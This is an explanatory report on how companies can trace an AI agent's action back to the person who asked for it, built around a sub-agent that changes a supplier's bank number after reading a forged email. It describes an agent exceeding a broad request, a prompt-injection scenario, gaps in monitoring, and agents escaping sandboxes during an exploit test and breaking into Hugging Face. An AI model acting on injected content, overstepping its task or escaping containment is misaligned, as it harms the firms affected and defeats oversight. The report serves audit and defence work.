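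Several individual drafts deal more directly with agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would add the agent's identity to a transaction token, but its design has changed quickly. One April 2026 version introduced new fields called "actor" and "principal", and the next, dated 11 April, used the existing "act" and "sub" fields instead. A company that had built its logs around the earlier names would have had to rebuild them.

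*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness of the nested names. It points out that the RFC has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a delegation path, and proposes six options that disclose different amounts of the path. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent an actor across token types or to classify what kind of thing the actor is. Without that classification, a log might contain the name "assistant" without showing whether it refers to software or to a person with that job title.

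The most relevant draft for Dana is *Txn Challenge* (Rosomakho and colleagues, 2026), which covers approving single transactions. As DeCock describes it, the accounting system could reject the sub-agent's request and return a signed description of the exact change and why it needs approval. The agent software would send this description to the authorization server, which would decide who must approve the change. Once that person agreed, the server would issue a token for the change, and the accounting system would check that the token matched it. Because the accounting system writes the description, the agent can't get approval for one thing and do another. An agent's own "are you sure?" box doesn't offer this protection, because the accounting system can't verify what the user saw or clicked.

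Some people think existing standards are nearly enough. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, explains how to apply them to agents without defining a new protocol. The IETF's page for the draft lists it as replaced by a document named as one of the workload identity working group's own, which suggests that the group has adopted it.

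The IETF may also set up a working group on how agents communicate. According to the IETF's minutes of a July 2026 meeting, people in the room supported creating the group but not its initial scope. The group probably wouldn't settle questions about delegation, since the IETF's slides for it leave identity and authorization to existing groups.

The OpenID Foundation develops standards for logging in and sharing identity. Its nearest work in DeCock's survey is the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which concerns how long authority lasts. It lets systems notify each other immediately when, for example, someone ends a session or changes a credential, so a service can cut off access before a token expires. It could help stop an agent after Dana's access ended, but it wouldn't record who delegated the task. The Foundation published the main specification in 2025, and a profile to make different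 companies' versions work together was due for a vote by 10 October 2026.

| Work | What it could add to the path | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, Jones and colleagues | User, current actor and earlier actors | IETF standard since January 2020 |
| Identity chaining, Schwenkschuster and colleagues | The user's identity across organisations | Approved by the IESG; awaiting publication in October 2026 |
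| Transaction tokens, Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Transaction ID, purpose and fixed details | Working-group draft; not yet sent to the IESG in November 2026 |
| Transaction tokens for agents, Raut | The agent's identity | Individual draft, May 2026 |
| Actor chains, Prasad and colleagues | Rules for preserving and checking the path | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| Actor profile, McGuinness | Consistent names and types for actors | Individual draft, April 2026 |
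| Transaction approval, Rosomakho and colleagues | Approval of one exact change | Individual draft, June 2026 |

### Would a perfect chain show that Dana wanted the change?

Suppose all this work succeeds, and the accounting system receives a complete, signed chain from Dana through the assistant, the sub-agent and the connector. The stated purpose is to deal with the overdue invoice from Harlow Paper. The chain would show an investigator that Dana hadn't typed the number herself, and it would identify the assistant.

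It wouldn't show that Dana wanted the new number. She had never seen the number, and her request was too broad to settle whether it covered bank details. A narrower purpose would help, but to state one, Dana would already need to know what was holding up the payment, which is what she wanted the assistant to find out.

Approval of the exact change would be much better evidence. If Dana had seen the old and new numbers and clicked "approve", her employer could fairly conclude that she had authorised the replacement. But she might have assumed that the assistant had checked the number, or approved it in a hurry along with ten other requests. If the screen didn't show that the number came from an email, she would have had little reason to be suspicious. She also couldn't have told from the two account numbers alone which one belonged to Harlow Paper, however carefully she looked.

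Under the approval draft, the authorization server could send the request to someone other than Dana, such as a compliance team. For new bank details, that is probably better, provided the approver phones the supplier on a number the company already had.

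## What enterprise identity and audit systems record

Suppose the accounting connector received a token that identified Dana and both of her agents. An investigator can use those names a month later only if some system saved them. The names would most likely be in the identity provider's logs, the audit logs of office and cloud software, or the accounting system's own audit trail. Vendors designed most of these logs to record the actions of people and ordinary programs, and are now adding fields for agents.

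Microsoft gives agents their own kind of identity, and a security researcher has published the raw log entries from his tests of it.

### How Microsoft labels an agent

Microsoft Entra is an identity provider that many companies use for staff logins. An agent in Entra can have its own identity, created from a template called a blueprint, which several agents can share. *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber's series for the security company Red Canary, shows how each of the three ways an agent can sign in appears in the logs.

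| How the agent acts | Identities in the sign-in entry |
|---|---|
| On its own | The agent and its blueprint |
| Through a user account made for the agent | That account, the agent it belongs to and the blueprint |
| On behalf of a signed-in person | The agent, the person and the blueprint |

Only the last of these entries identifies a person. For the other two, an investigator can look up the agent in Microsoft Entra's directory, which lists its owners and sponsors. They are responsible for the agent but may have had nothing to do with a particular task. If the sub-agent had signed in on its own, the investigator might find that its sponsor is an IT manager who has never heard of Harlow Paper.

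Entra marks agents with a field called "agentType". According to Microsoft, the field can appear on the identity that started an action, the one that performed it and the one it affected. Any value other than "notAgentic" means an agent was involved.

### A test email about an invoice

In May 2026, Graeber used an agent identity called Agent001 to send an email on his own behalf to an outside address. Microsoft Purview, where companies search their Microsoft 365 audit records, had an entry for the email that listed both the agent's ID and Graeber's address, so a reader could tell that Graeber hadn't acted alone.

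The entry also gave the time, operation, recipient and subject line, but not the text of the email, a prompt or a purpose. The software had sent the email with the option to save a copy in the Sent folder turned off, so an investigator might have trouble finding out what the email contained.

Graeber needed other logs to fill in the details. The IP address in the first entry belonged to Microsoft's servers. A second log, for the interface that software uses to reach Microsoft 365, recorded the address the request actually came from. It also listed the permissions in the agent's token, including the permission to send mail, which allowed the action.

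The sign-in log showed that the agent had obtained its token 20 seconds before the email went out. But Graeber found no field that directly identified the login as made on behalf of a person. He could infer it from two values, one marking the caller as an agent and the other marking the user as "notAgentic", because he had tried each kind of login and compared the results. An auditor who had not made that comparison could easily take "notAgentic" to mean that no agent took part.

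Another log showed that Graeber had consented to the agent acting for users about 21 minutes before the email. The entry gave the type of consent as "AllPrincipals", the value Microsoft uses when consent covers everyone in the organisation. If an administrator at Dana's company had set up her assistant this way, the consent entry would identify the administrator, and Dana might never have given consent herself.

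Surapani and colleagues describe an agent's tool call by seven things, which are useful for judging such records: the ordered chain of principals, the operation, the target, the values sent, the delegated permissions, the time and session, and evidence of where the content came from. Graeber's entries cover the operation, the target, the permissions and the session. They record only some of the values, and two principals with nobody in between. They lack the evidence of where the content came from, which would lead an investigator to the supplier's email.

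The email, interface and sign-in entries all list PowerShell, a tool for running scripts, as the calling software, so Graeber may well have sent the email from a script without a language model choosing anything. The agent ID in the entry is evidence of whose credentials the software used, but it doesn't prove that a model decided to send the email.

### Two possible entries for Dana's change

The accounting system in Dana's story isn't a Microsoft product, but it could log her change in either of two ways. A system that received only Dana's identity might produce this invented entry:

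```
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:09Z",
  "operation": "UpdateSupplier",
  "supplier": "Harlow Paper",
  "field": "account number",
  "result": "Succeeded",
  "userId": "dana@company.example"
}
```

A system that also received the agent's identity, and saved it in the way Purview did in Graeber's test, might produce this one:

```
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:09Z",
  "operation": "UpdateSupplier",
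  "supplier": "Harlow Paper",
  "field": "account number",
  "result": "Succeeded",
  "userId": "dana@company.example",
  "agentId": "finance-sub-agent",
  "agentBlueprintId": "finance-agents",
  "tokenId": "G7x-41",
  "clientRequestId": "eea7-92"
}
```

An auditor could infer from the first entry that something with access to Dana's account made the change and that the account had permission to make it. The auditor couldn't tell whether Dana typed the number herself, but might well assume she did and start by asking her why.

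The second entry makes it very unlikely that she typed it into the accounting system. The auditor could also use the token ID to find the sign-in entry, which would show when the agent got its access and with what permissions, and the agent ID to find the consent record and the sponsor. This might save days in a fraud investigation.

The second entry doesn't prove that the agent went beyond its instructions. The entry would be exactly the same if Dana had dictated the new account number to her assistant. The assistant doesn't appear in the entry either, because there is room for only one agent. The shared blueprint shows only that the sub-agent came from a particular template, which many other agents could also have come from.

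### Agents that look like ordinary software

Agent labels are useful only if the system records them correctly. In another of his tests, Graeber had Agent001 add a new credential to a blueprint. Entra's audit log, which records changes to accounts and settings, gave the agent's name but labelled it "notAgentic" and left the blueprint field blank. The sign-in log correctly labelled the same identity as an agent. A company that used the agent label to search its audit log would have missed this change, and a new credential can let an attacker take over every agent made from that blueprint.

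Graeber notes that Entra Agent ID was still in public preview at the time, so Microsoft may have fixed this since. A company can check by having a test agent make a harmless change and looking at the label. It should also check how it downloads its logs. Microsoft says its interface returns two of the label's values, including the one for an agent's own user account, only if the request includes an extra header. A script written before the new labels probably doesn't send that header.

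Companies' existing monitoring can miss agents too. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that agents' sign-in and activity logs have the same format as those of other software identities, so security teams can monitor agents in much the same way. But Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing rules and alerts don't recognise the new agent labels. A security team that hasn't updated its rules could have complete records of its agents and still fail to notice the agents among thousands of routine logins by other software.

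Another company may also hold part of the evidence. If Dana's employer uses an agent from an outside developer, the developer manages the blueprint's credentials. According to Datadog, those credentials don't appear in the employer's Entra directory. An attacker who broke into the developer's systems could add a credential there and sign in as the employer's agent. The employer's log would show the agent's sign-ins, but the employer would need the developer's records to learn who had added the credential.

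Some administrative actions may not appear in the audit log at all. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck searched for changes to the agents available in Microsoft 365. The log showed him blocking other agents, but it contained nothing about Microsoft's prebuilt agents or the agents that staff make in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product, even when he blocked them. This gap matters less for the invoice than for questions such as who switched a dangerous agent back on.

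### Where Purview keeps the prompt

If Dana's assistant were one of Microsoft's Copilot products, Purview would be the obvious place to look for her request. Microsoft lists the fields in its audit records for Copilot, and several bear on why an agent acted:

- the agent's ID, name and version;
- the name and version of the model;
- the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, and whether it read, created or modified them;
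- a flag for each resource in which Microsoft detected an attempt to give the model hidden instructions;
- an ID for each message, with a flag that shows whether it was a prompt or a reply.

The record contains no field for the text of those messages. According to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, the audit log includes a conversation ID but not the transcript. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a guide by an IT practitioner, likewise finds that an audit entry shows that a conversation took place and which files it involved, but not its wording.

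Microsoft's guide to Agent 365, a service for managing a company's agents, could also give customers the wrong impression of what the audit log contains. Microsoft says there that prompts and responses "are captured in the unified audit log", but also that they are stored in a user's mailbox. Most likely, the audit log records that each message existed and the mailbox holds the text. A second Purview tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI, combines the audit records with the text, but Microsoft says only that it "attempts to retrieve" the text. For Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for security staff, Microsoft says that this tool is currently the only one that includes the text.

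Keeping the text apart from the audit log makes sense for privacy, since many people may need to search the log but few of them need to read everyone's chats. The two can therefore be kept for different lengths of time. If a company sets Purview to keep the text of Copilot conversations for zero days, the audit entries will remain. An investigator would then see that Dana sent a message at 09:13 but could not read it in Purview.

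The list of accessed resources might be more useful than the prompt. If the list included the emailed notice from Harlow Paper, the investigator could retrieve it from the mailbox and compare the account numbers. Like a transcript, though, the list wouldn't show how much the notice influenced the agent.

The flag for hidden instructions comes closest to recording a reason for harmful behaviour. If it were set on the email, the investigator would strongly suspect what had happened. But a forged notice can falsely state that the supplier has moved banks without containing any hidden instructions, and a detector that looks for attempts to command the model might miss it. So an unset flag shouldn't reassure anyone that the email was genuine.

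Microsoft describes a field in Purview's audit records for the name and rules of a policy that blocked or restricted access to a resource. It documents no equivalent field for access that succeeded. An investigator could therefore learn which rule stopped Copilot from opening the payroll file, but would have to look elsewhere for the rule that let it read the supplier's email.

Purview's standard auditing covers Microsoft's own assistants and agents built in Copilot Studio. To log other companies' AI applications, the customer generally has to turn on a service that charges by the record, and Microsoft keeps those records for 180 days. Copilot Studio does not log some channels, so a conversation with an agent through one of them might leave no entry.

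Copilot Studio does log changes to the agents themselves. Microsoft lists events for creating, publishing and sharing an agent, changing how it authenticates, and updating its components. The log has a field for details of what changed. If someone in Dana's company had loosened the agent's settings the week before, this log could show who did it, provided the details are specific enough to identify the setting.

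### The assistant's order to the sub-agent

Most of the logs described so far have no place to record the assistant's broadly worded order to its sub-agent. Agent 365 comes closer, since Microsoft says its auditing covers messages between people and agents, messages between agents, and agents' use of tools.

eDiscovery, the part of Purview that finds and exports evidence for legal cases, covers only messages between people and agents, as do Purview's retention policies. For Dana's invoice, an investigator might be able to export her request and the assistant's final report, but the order to the sub-agent might be recorded only as an event in the audit log, without its text.

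A developer can fill this gap by adding monitoring code to the agent. Microsoft calls this code a required component of Agent 365 and bases it on OpenTelemetry, the open standard for traces. The code sends records to Purview and to Defender, Microsoft's security product. The format Microsoft describes has separate records for starting an agent, running a tool, calling a model and producing a message. Every record below the top one must identify its parent, and calls between agents have extra mandatory fields. A correct set of records would show that the assistant started the sub-agent.

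These records can also contain the order itself. According to Microsoft, a setting that removes input messages from the records of an agent starting is off by default. A developer might understandably turn it on to keep confidential text out of the monitoring system, but doing so would also remove the best evidence of what the assistant asked for.

Like any trace, this record depends on the developer's code reporting each step correctly. Some of the fields are also missing from the table that security staff search in Defender, so an employer should check that it can retrieve the messages before relying on them.

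### AWS and Google Cloud

Companies that run agents on a cloud platform also have the platform's audit logs. AWS CloudTrail records calls to Amazon's cloud services, and each entry describes the caller. An agent on AWS usually works under a role, a set of permissions that software can take on temporarily, and the entry then identifies the role and the session. The entry has no general marker for an agent, so a role called "invoice-tool" could be used by a language model or an ordinary script.

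CloudTrail can record the person behind the role in two fields. The "sourceIdentity" field holds a name that the software supplies when it first takes on a role. The name stays the same if the software then switches to another role, so Dana's name could still appear after several switches. The "onBehalfOf" field holds the ID of a user in AWS's own directory service, for applications that pass the user's identity along. Both fields depend on how the company set up the agent. If neither is filled in, the entry would identify the role but not the person. CloudTrail can also record which AWS service made a call for someone else, and it often includes the values in the request. It has no standard field for the purpose of the call or the policy that allowed it.

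Google Cloud Audit Logs record hand-offs better. Each entry has a field for the main caller, typically a person's email address or a service account. If one identity borrowed a service account to make the call, a delegation field can list the identities behind it in their original order. For example, if the assistant and the sub-agent each had a service account, and the assistant used its own to borrow the sub-agent's, both could appear in the entry. The delegation field captures a hand-off only if the agents pass authority through Google's identity system, so it does not show when an assistant simply sends its sub-agent a message.

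Google's entries also list the permission that the system checked and whether that permission was granted, so they record the rule that Purview leaves out for successful access. The calling software can also fill in a field for a reason, such as a ticket number. If an agent wrote "supplier has changed banks" there, the audit log would contain a stated rationale, but it would be no more reliable than any other stated rationale.

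Both platforms log some data reads only if the customer turns that logging on. If an agent read a forged notice from a storage folder on either platform, the logs might record the agent's changes but not what it read.

| Log | Agent | Person | Agents in between | Prompt or purpose | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra sign-in log | Yes, with a label | If the agent acts for someone | No parent agent | None | Permissions in the token |
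| Purview, Copilot entries | ID, name and version | User | None listed | Message IDs only | Only when a policy blocks or restricts access |
| Agent 365 monitoring records | Yes, if the developer adds the code | Depends on the code | Parent record | Input messages by default | Not specified |
| AWS CloudTrail | Role and session | If the company sets it up | Sometimes an AWS service | None | None for allowed calls |
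| Google Cloud Audit Logs | Service account | Caller, or an identity behind it | Delegation list | Reason, if the caller supplies one | Permission and result |

### Approvals and degrees of autonomy

An identity provider can produce stronger evidence of authority if it asks someone for approval before the agent acts. With Auth0, an agent can request permission through a notification on the user's phone. The agent receives a token only after the user approves. Auth0 says its logs can show when the agent made the request and whether the user approved it, denied it or let it expire.

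These logs would also record refusals, which ordinary access logs tend to lack. If the agent had been refused permission and then found another way to change the number, the refusal would be very important evidence. In Auth0's own example, though, the permission requested is to "export customers", which is a category of action. The log would show that Dana approved the new account number only if the notification displayed that number and the company saved the notification's contents.

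Applications can also record how much freedom an agent had. Microsoft documents a log for agents that handle IT incidents, with fields for the agent's name, its level of autonomy and the response plan that applied. The log separates incidents that an agent resolved from those where it only assisted. It also has an entry for every model call, with the model and token counts, so it combines a record of the agent's work with some of the data in a provider's usage log.

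An accounting system could copy this design fairly easily. One field could show whether the sub-agent needed approval to change suppliers, and a link to the plan would let a reader trace who wrote it. The application vendor would only need to save existing settings and wouldn't need access to the conversation.

### What companies can trace in practice

Any of these logs can also fail. In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could give a user information from a file without recording in the audit log that it had accessed the file. Microsoft fixed the fault but didn't publish a formal vulnerability notice, so customers who weren't following the news could have gone on treating their older logs as complete. If an investigator finds that a file is missing from the list of resources in a log from that period, that is only weak evidence that Copilot never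 opened it.

It is hard to say how many companies could trace a change like the one to Harlow Paper's account. The most widely quoted figure is 28%, the share of organisations that said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. It comes from a survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Strata has an interest in a low number because it sells identity software to companies that can't trace agents' actions this way.

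But the figure could also be too high, because respondents report what they believe about their systems, and few will have checked by picking an agent's action at random and trying to trace it to a person. A security manager who had bought Entra Agent ID might reasonably have answered yes without knowing that the audit log could label an agent "notAgentic".

A sponsor is the person who answers for an agent, so a company could pass this test by keeping a good list of agents and their owners. For Dana's invoice, that list might lead to the manager in IT, but it wouldn't show that Dana made the request or that the assistant widened it. Probably fewer companies could trace a particular action back through every agent to the person who asked for it than can find a sponsor, but the survey doesn't measure this.

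Graeber's tests are better evidence than the survey of what the logs contain, although they cover only one vendor, a preview product and a handful of actions. A company could run a similar test in a few days. It would take ten changes that its agents made last month, give an auditor only the logs, and count how often the auditor correctly identifies the agent, the person and the request. The company would learn more about its own logs this way than from the survey.

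## Matching the provider's record to the enterprise's record

An auditor who finds the change to Harlow Paper's account in the accounting system still has to find the conversation behind it. The two records are usually in different companies' systems, and often they have no identifier in common. Dana's case might leave these four lines, which are invented and simplified:

```
identity provider  08:58:30  dana  token G7x-41 issued to assistant
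agent transcript   09:14:07  dana  session A: set Harlow Paper account to ...4471
connector          09:14:09  dana  update tool, success, 310 ms
accounting system  09:14:09  dana  Harlow Paper account ...8820 -> ...4471
```

The transcript contains Dana's request and the tool call, and the accounting system's line confirms that the number changed. Dana's name is the only value that appears in all four lines.

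### Matching by user and time

The investigator could look in Dana's transcripts for a supplier update shortly before 09:14:09. This would probably work if she had only one session open. The time window can't be very narrow, though, because clocks on different systems disagree slightly and a transcript gives the times of the model calls, not of the action between them. Suppose the investigator searches the preceding 30 seconds.

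Suppose Dana also has agents tidying up the supplier list in other sessions, and each updates a supplier about once a minute, at random times. Each extra session adds half a candidate on average. With *k* extra sessions, the chance that the right call is the only candidate is e^(−*k*/2), which is 61% for one extra session and 22% for three. If ten other agents work under the same login, the chance is less than 1%.

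The user's name can also be unreliable. When staff call Claude Tag in a Slack channel, it works under an identity that the whole organisation shares, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields in its telemetry to identify the caller.

The new account number is a better clue in Dana's case because it appears in both the transcript and the accounting system. Matching on content works well for a value this distinctive, but it works badly when an agent marks forty invoices as approved, because the calls differ only in the invoice number and some logs omit the values the agent sent. It can also fail if the connector is slow and the agent sends the same change again. The transcript would then contain two identical calls, and the investigator couldn't tell which one changed the books.

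### Passing an identifier along

Matching is much easier if each system that receives a call logs its correlation identifier, a random value that the agent software creates when Dana sends her request and includes in every call. An investigator who finds the identifier in the accounting entry can search the other logs for it, even if Dana had several sessions open.

In a trace, each step, or span, also has its own identifier and stores the identifier of the span that called it, which is its parent. A complete trace of the account change might include these spans, all with the trace identifier 7f3a:

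| Span | Parent | Step | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | None | Handle Dana's request | Assistant |
| b2 | a1 | Run the sub-agent | Assistant |
| c3 | b2 | Search the mailbox | Sub-agent |
| d4 | b2 | Call the update tool | Sub-agent |
| e5 | d4 | Handle the update request | Connector |
| f6 | e5 | Replace the account number | Accounting system |

An investigator can start at f6 and follow the parents back to Dana's request.

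For this to work, each piece of software has to pass its position in the trace to the next one. When the sub-agent's software calls the connector, it adds a header called "traceparent", which contains the trace identifier, 7f3a, and the current span, d4. The connector reads the header, creates span e5 and stores d4 as its parent. When the connector calls the accounting system, it sends a new header with 7f3a and e5.

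If the connector doesn't send the new header, the accounting system will record no trace identifier, or will start an unrelated trace in which f6 has no parent. The steps up to e5 would still be linked, so the investigator would have to match only one hop by time or content, but that hop leads to the changed number. An accounting system that belongs to another company could also ignore the header even if the connector sent it.

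The trace doesn't include the login. Dana's assistant got its token about a quarter of an hour before her request created the trace, so the identity provider's log line can't contain the trace identifier, 7f3a. To link the login to the trace, the connector or the accounting system would have to log the token's identifier, G7x-41, next to the trace identifier.

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is fine for finding out why an application is slow, but a company that wants to use traces as evidence should keep every trace in which an agent changed something.

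### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

Traces are easier to search if every product uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to provide those names, but they aren't finished. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, but on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) wrote on its blog that it had found no public timeline for making them stable. It considered the core concepts settled but warned that names and structures might still change.

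Two products can therefore follow the conventions and still use different names. OpenTelemetry tells makers of software written for version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default and let customers opt in to the new ones. A search for only one name could miss some of a company's agents.

The conventions recommend several fields that help with a replay, such as the exact model that replied and the temperature. They also call for the random seed if the request included one, and reusing that seed makes the same reply more likely. But the messages, the system prompt and the tool definitions are all opt-in, so a company that accepts the defaults could record the settings for a replay without the context it needs.

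### Telemetry from Claude Code and other Anthropic agents

A clerk like Dana probably wouldn't use Claude Code, which is for programmers, but her employer might have built her assistant with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers. Anthropic says the SDK can also export traces, metrics and log events in OpenTelemetry's format.

Anthropic documents Claude Code's telemetry up to at least version 2.1.312. Once a company turns it on, each event has a "prompt.id" that links it to the prompt that triggered it, and each tool call has its own identifier. Since version 2.1.310, events from a sub-agent also include its identifier and, if another sub-agent started it, its parent's. The transcripts in Anthropic's Compliance API have no such fields, so the telemetry is much better for separating a sub-agent's work from the assistant's.

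Traces are a beta feature that has to be turned on separately. When tracing is on, a sub-agent's spans appear under the tool call that started it. Claude Code sends the traceparent header to Anthropic's API and to connectors it reaches over HTTP, but a company that routes its model calls through its own proxy has to turn the header on. Claude Code doesn't send the header to third-party model providers.

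Other tools can leave out the sub-agent's actions. LangChain's software for building and monitoring agents can trace sessions of Claude Managed Agents, another Anthropic product, but only at the top level. Its trace of Dana's request might show the assistant starting the sub-agent and later receiving its report, but not the mailbox search or the account change in between.

By default, Claude Code's telemetry leaves out most of the text, redacting the user's prompt and the model's reply. If the employer had set up the accounting connector itself, the record of the permission decision would give the tool's name only as "mcp_tool". An investigator would learn that the agent ran something through a connector, how long it took and how many bytes went in and out. Separate settings add prompts, replies, tool inputs and tool output. Claude Code cuts each tool input value at 512 characters, which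 is long enough to include an account number.

Another setting saves almost everything a replay needs. It records each request to the model in full, including the system prompt, tool definitions and earlier messages, and matches it with the reply. If the company sends these records with its other telemetry, Claude Code cuts each one off at 60 KB by default. If Claude Code writes them to files instead, they are complete except for the model's reasoning, which it redacts from requests and replies. The company should probably turn this setting on for any agent that can change payment details. It should also restrict access to the files, because they will contain every email the agent reads.

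Cowork's telemetry is more limited. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says that Cowork exports nothing until an administrator sets a destination, and that current versions of the desktop app then send only metadata unless a device policy adds the text. (Some older versions sent text unless the policy turned it off.) Sessions that staff start on the web or a phone, and scheduled tasks in the cloud, send only metadata regardless of the policy. For those, the enterprise can look for the conversation in the Compliance API.

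Cowork's events also have a "prompt.id", but Anthropic offers trace identifiers for Cowork only in beta and only on third-party deployments, where a company runs Claude through another provider. In an ordinary Cowork deployment, an investigator could link the account change to Dana's prompt but couldn't use a trace identifier to follow the change into the accounting system.

### Tracing in OpenAI's agent software

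OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer toolkit, traces agents by default. According to OpenObserve, a monitoring company, when one agent hands a conversation to another, the second agent's span is a child of the first agent's span. A developer can also group several runs so that an investigator can find all the work on a single conversation.

These links cover what happens inside the developer's program. They probably wouldn't extend to the accounting system unless the developer also sent an identifier to the connector. OpenAI lets developers add code that receives each trace and span as it starts and ends, so Dana's employer could keep its own copy. The employer should run a test task to check whether that copy includes the text of emails and tool calls.

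Tracing isn't available to organisations with zero data retention, presumably because the traces normally go to OpenAI's servers. These organisations would need another tracing tool.

No tracing tool that runs on the customer's side can save reasoning text that the provider withholds.

### Called, authorised or caused

A trace of Dana's request shows that the assistant started the sub-agent and that the sub-agent called the update tool. It doesn't show that Dana wanted either action, because her request would be the ancestor of every span even if the agents had acted against her wishes.

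Evidence that Dana authorised a step has to come from somewhere else, such as a token or an approval. Claude Code and Cowork record permission decisions and whether each came from a person's answer, a setting or the company's own code. Cowork records "user_permanent" when Dana clicks "Yes, and don't ask again", and again each time that saved choice allows a later call. An investigator who found this label next to the account change might conclude that Dana had approved the new number, when she had approved an update to another supplier's address in August and never saw the account change.

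Claude Code's traces can help here because they record the time spent waiting for a decision in a separate span. If that wait lasted a few milliseconds, no person read the request. When the decision came from a setting, though, the record doesn't show which one.

A trace contains even less evidence of causes. In the table of spans, the mailbox search and the account change have the same parent, and no link connects them. The trace would look the same if the sub-agent had ignored the email and made up the number.

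Claude Code comes closer with one field that records which connector's result a model request used, so the request that led to the account change might have the mailbox connector's name on it. (By default, Claude Code replaces the name of a connector that the company configured itself with "custom".) Versions before 2.1.222 put a connector's name on every request after a connector call, whether or not the request used the result, so older records overstate how much material came from connectors. Even a correct entry shows only that the search results reached the model, not that the email changed the model's choice.

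### What is left after a month and after a year

All of this assumes the records still exist. Dana's agent changed the account number on 7 October. Suppose Harlow Paper complains on 7 November, 31 days later, and nobody has exported the records.

The table shows how long each record lasts. The periods for OpenAI and Anthropic come from documentation dated late 2026. Those for Microsoft, AWS and Google are long-standing defaults that can depend on the customer's plan, so an employer should confirm the periods that apply to it.

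| Record | How long it lasts | Who could remove or change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compliance logs, including Codex and custom agents | 30 days | OpenAI describes entries as immutable |
| Responses stored by OpenAI's API | At least 30 days; none with storage off or under zero data retention | The developer can turn storage off |
| Anthropic, local session transcripts | 6 years, or the company's own period; 30 days at most with special settings for US health data; none under zero data retention | An administrator, through the retention setting |
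| Anthropic, remote session transcripts | No set period | Anyone who can delete the session, its chat or, for Claude Tag, its Slack channel |
| Anthropic's Activity Feed | 6 years, whatever period the company sets for chats | No customer control documented |
| Claude Code's own transcript on the user's machine | 30 days | The user |
| Exported telemetry | As long as the company chooses | The user before export; the company's administrators afterwards |
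| Microsoft Entra sign-in and audit logs | 30 days on paid plans | Customers can't normally edit entries |
| Microsoft Purview audit log | 180 days as standard | Customers can't normally edit entries |
| AWS CloudTrail event history | 90 days | Administrators can delete longer-lasting copies, but not the history |
| Google Cloud Audit Logs | 400 days for administrative changes; 30 days for data access | Administrators can shorten the period for data access |
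| Accounting system's audit trail | Often years, depending on the product | Depends on the product |

OpenAI keeps the log of a custom ChatGPT agent's run for 30 days, so if Dana used one, the log expired the day before the complaint. Entra's sign-in entry has expired too. Dana may still have the conversation in her ChatGPT history, and the accounting system still has its entry. But most of the evidence of why the agent acted is gone, along with some of the best evidence of whose access it used.

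If Dana used Cowork on her own machine, Anthropic will by default still have the transcript after a year, including her request, the text of the email and the tool call. Most of the identity evidence will have expired by then, including the sign-in entry, Purview's standard records and CloudTrail's event history. The employer might be able to explain the change fairly well but not show which token and permissions the agent used. An OpenAI customer might by then have only an accounting entry that names Dana.

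With zero data retention, an employer that hasn't saved the conversations itself starts an investigation with roughly the records that other companies have left after a month. Anthropic also lets business customers set a retention period, but it must be at least 30 days.

A short retention period can delete the instruction while the record of the action remains. Anthropic applies the limit to each model call separately, so in a session that Dana kept open for weeks, her original request would expire first. The transcript would begin with a placeholder and then show the agent changing the account.

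### Who could tamper with the evidence

Dana could delete the transcript on her own machine or a Cowork chat that ran in the cloud, but not Anthropic's copy of a local session. In Anthropic's add-ins for office applications, deleting a conversation hides it from the user, but the session stays in the export until its retention period ends.

Administrators have more power over the records, and some may not realise it. If someone deletes a Slack channel or removes Claude Tag from it, the transcripts of Claude Tag's sessions there disappear, even though nobody changed a setting at Anthropic. Shortening the retention period for local sessions immediately removes older activity from the export. But Anthropic stores each message for the period that applied when it captured the message, so changing the setting back might recover that activity. A company that holds its own encryption key can also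 make its transcripts unreadable by disabling the key. The export then returns an error, which an investigator can at least notice.

Telemetry normally starts on the user's own machine. Unless the company has locked the setting, a programmer can turn off Claude Code's export, and so can the settings file in a software project the programmer downloads. Someone with full control of the machine could probably also send false events. If the user is the suspect, the telemetry is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's own record of the same session.

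Exporting the records daily prevents them from expiring, but it gives the employer's own administrators control over the copies. Designs that use cryptography to expose later edits are mostly still drafts and prototypes. In the meantime, the archive should belong to someone who doesn't set up the agents or approve payments.

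## What investigators could reconstruct from logs in real incidents

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, the agents' developer and an outside organisation each published an account of the break-in, based on different records. This makes the incident the best test so far of how useful such records are.

OpenAI was running the agents to measure how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out through a shared server for software packages, found login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems.

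### What Hugging Face could tell from its own logs

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits an automated system that uses a language model to sort through security data. The system flagged the break-in from a combination of signals, as no single alert revealed the agents.

According to Philipp Dubach's blog summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The timeline covers 17,613 actions, starting on 9 July. Hugging Face had its own AI agents read this log, and within hours they reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

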